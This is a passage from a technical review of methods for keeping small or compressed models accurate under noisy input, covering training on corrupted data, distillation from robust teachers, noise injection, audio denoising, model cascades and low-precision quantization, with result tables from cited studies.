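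The evidence on transfer is mixed. Wiemann and colleagues found that Gaussian noise also lowered the error on blur, weather and digital corruptions by 2.9. *Lost in Pruning* concludes that retraining restores robustness only for shifts that the developers have modeled. Even its successes come from a fairly easy test, because the training corruptions and the held-out corruptions both included noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

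A stricter test would hold back a whole category of noise from training. For a camera, the developers could train on grain, blur and compression at several severities and keep rain for the final test. If rain still causes a large excess loss, more training on grain is unlikely to fix it.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation can pass on robustness as well as accuracy. In *Towards improving robustness of compressed CNNs*, Hoffmann, Agnihotri and colleagues (2021) trained small convolutional students on clean images only, using larger teachers trained on altered images. The students' performance on corrupted images improved by up to 12%. Better clean accuracy doesn't explain this gain, since the best teacher's students were no more accurate on clean images than the other students. However, a teacher's own robustness did not fully predict how much its students would gain. One teacher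 trained on Instagram pictures passed on less robustness than its scores suggested.

Hoffmann and colleagues then gave the students altered images too. The table shows errors on 100 ImageNet classes. Each network's excess loss is relative to the first row.

| Network | Nonzero parameters (millions) | Clean error | Corrupted error | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, altered images | 22.4 | 6.2% | 20.6% | |
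| The same, half its weights pruned | 11.1 | 7.3% | 20.8% | −0.9 |
| ResNet-18, altered images and distillation | 11.2 | 10.6% | 26.0% | 1.0 |
| ResNet-18, altered images | 11.2 | 13.0% | 28.0% | 0.6 |
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 11.2 | 11.9% | 50.7% | 24.4 |

Training on altered images cut ResNet-18's error on corrupted images by 22.7 points. Adding distillation cut it by another 2.0 points, but error on clean images also fell by 2.4, so at that stage distillation made ResNet-18 generally better without making it less fragile. The pruned ResNet-50 did best at this size, but pruning whole filters, which would actually shrink the file, worked less well. The ResNet-50s were public models that had apparently been trained on all of ImageNet, which may also have helped the pruned one.

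*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) provides the closest confirmation for Transformers. The teacher and student start from the same pretrained weights. The teacher processes a clean image, while the student processes a distorted copy. Training reduces the differences between their vectors for the whole image, their vectors for each patch, and the attention each patch receives.

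| Distortion | Fine-tuning on distorted images | Distillation, then the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 87.5% | 88.8% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| Moderate blur | 87.5% | 89.1% |
| Strong blur | 80.1% | 83.9% |

The gains are modest, and the distilled models also had 25 extra passes through the distorted images. Matching only the vector for the whole image gave most of the benefit, reaching 84.1% under strong noise. The distilled models still performed better when the distortion was stronger than in training. But Alexis and colleagues had to train a separate model for each kind of distortion, which would multiply the memory needed on a device.

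Their student is also as large as its teacher, so the experiment doesn't show how much robustness a smaller student would keep. Gandhi and colleagues' distilled Whisper is smaller than its teacher and held up well in pub noise, but it kept the teacher's entire encoder. *RobustDistiller* (2023) applies the idea to smaller versions of the speech Transformers wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM. According to *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the teacher's targets come from clean speech. A small added network is also trained to rebuild the clean recording from the student's vectors, which pushes the student to keep information about the speech and drop the noise. This network is used only in training, so the device wouldn't need to store it.

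A related method works for typing errors in search engines. Campos (2023), in *Efficient and Robust Web Scale Language Model Based Retrieval, Generation, and Understanding*, aligned the vectors of misspelled queries with those of their clean versions after the main training. This cut the accuracy lost to typos by 55%, and the search engine didn't have to recompute its stored document vectors. Du and colleagues' difficulty-based distillation instead targets shortcuts in the training data and may not help with misspellings.

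### Noise inside the network

Developers can also add noise to a layer's output. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) compared a trained network's internal signals for clean and disturbed pictures. They then added random noise that was strongest in the directions in which the disturbance had moved those signals, froze the layers up to that point, and retrained the later ones on clean pictures.

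In a small convolutional network that recognizes clothing, adding structured noise raised accuracy under fairly strong motion blur from 30% to 64%. Noise of the same overall strength without this structure gave 29%. The method worked best in the early layers, and stronger noise lowered accuracy on clean images.

Noise shaped by one natural disturbance usually gave little or no protection against a different one. Gaussian and impulse noise were an exception, as were brightness and snow. The comparison also favors the method, because the structured noise contains information about blur that the other two networks lacked. Training directly on blurred pictures would use the same information, but Preble and colleagues didn't test this.

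Researchers have also added noise after the first layer of a small vision Transformer, but they tested it only against deliberate attacks. Structured noise helped at the best strength, in four training runs. It is unknown whether this also helps with blur or sensor grain, so for now there is better evidence for adding noise to the images themselves.

### Cleaning the input first

Removing noise before the input reaches the model sometimes helps, but it can also make recognition worse. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites an earlier method that cut word errors by over 30% on the CHiME-4 recordings. *When De-noising Hurts* (2025), however, found that denoising made modern recognizers much less accurate on medical speech. The table gives the semantic word error rate, which focuses on errors in meaning, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels.

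| Recognizer and noise | Noisy recording | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper, background noise | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet, background noise | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Whisper, short bursts | 8.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemini, short bursts | 6.4% | 9.5% |

Even at 50 decibels, where the noise is barely noticeable, cleaning the audio raised Whisper's error rate from 6.5% to 9.8%. A cleaning program can remove parts of the speech and leave artifacts that were absent from the recognizer's training data, although listeners may prefer the result.

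One way to limit the damage is to mix some of the noisy recording *x* back into the cleaned one *y*, as *Reducing the Gap Between Pretrained Speech Enhancement and Recognition Models* (2025) describes:

mixed signal = ω*x* + (1 − ω)*y*

With ω at 0.3, the recognizer receives a mix of 30% original signal and 70% cleaned signal. The best ω depends on the noise and the recognizer, so it needs testing with both. Cleaning also requires running a second program on every input.

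### Handing uncertain cases to a larger model

A small model can answer easy inputs itself and pass the rest to a larger one, as in Patel's combination of TinyBERT and DistilBERT. Patel used a confidence threshold to decide which inputs to pass on, but *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that this method has no formal guarantee of reliability.

Suppose a small model gets 200 of 1,000 noisy pictures wrong. Pictures on which its confidence falls below a threshold go to a larger model, which corrects 80% of the mistakes it receives. If 150 of the mistakes fall below the threshold, the larger model corrects 120 and 80 errors remain. If noise makes the small model overconfident, so that only 50 mistakes fall below the threshold, the larger model corrects 40 and 160 errors remain.

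*Gatekeeper* (2025) further trains the small model to be less confident when it is wrong. On wrong answers, training pushes the label probabilities toward equality, so with four labels each should end up at about 25%. On correct answers, the model should stay confident. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) points out that most tests of model cascades used clean data, and sets out to examine whether Gatekeeper's training still works on disturbed input. Developers should therefore set the confidence threshold on noisy examples and check how many mistakes it catches at each noise severity.

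The running cost depends on how many inputs the small model passes to the larger model. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) cut that number by up to 42.5% by using the small model's internal signals and a prediction of the larger model's confidence. If the larger model runs in a data center, the device also needs a safe response for when the connection fails, such as asking the user to repeat a command.

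### A larger model at lower precision

One gigabyte can hold about 500 million parameters at 16 bits or 2 billion at 4 bits. The larger 4-bit model is probably the better choice if memory is the main limit, the chip handles 4-bit weights efficiently, and the quantizer loses little accuracy on clean input. The comparison of the 4-bit DeiT-small with the full-precision DeiT-tiny supports this. An adapter like the one in *Recti-Q* might recover a little more accuracy.

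The larger quantized model can lose its advantage below 4 bits, where DeiT-small's accuracy on corrupted images fell sharply in *Recti-Q*. It may also be too slow, because quantization doesn't reduce the number of multiplications. DeiT-small needs roughly four times as many as DeiT-tiny, so the smaller model may be the better choice for a phone that overheats or a robot that must react quickly.

No published experiment seems to directly compare a small model with a quantized larger one under input noise at equal memory. The DeiT comparison combines results from two studies with different test conditions. Fang and colleagues compared each quantized code model with its own full-precision original, which takes up far more memory. A fair test would compare two sizes of model from one family on the same clean and noisy inputs, with the larger quantized until their file sizes match. It should also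 record time and energy per answer, since two models of equal file size can differ greatly in both.
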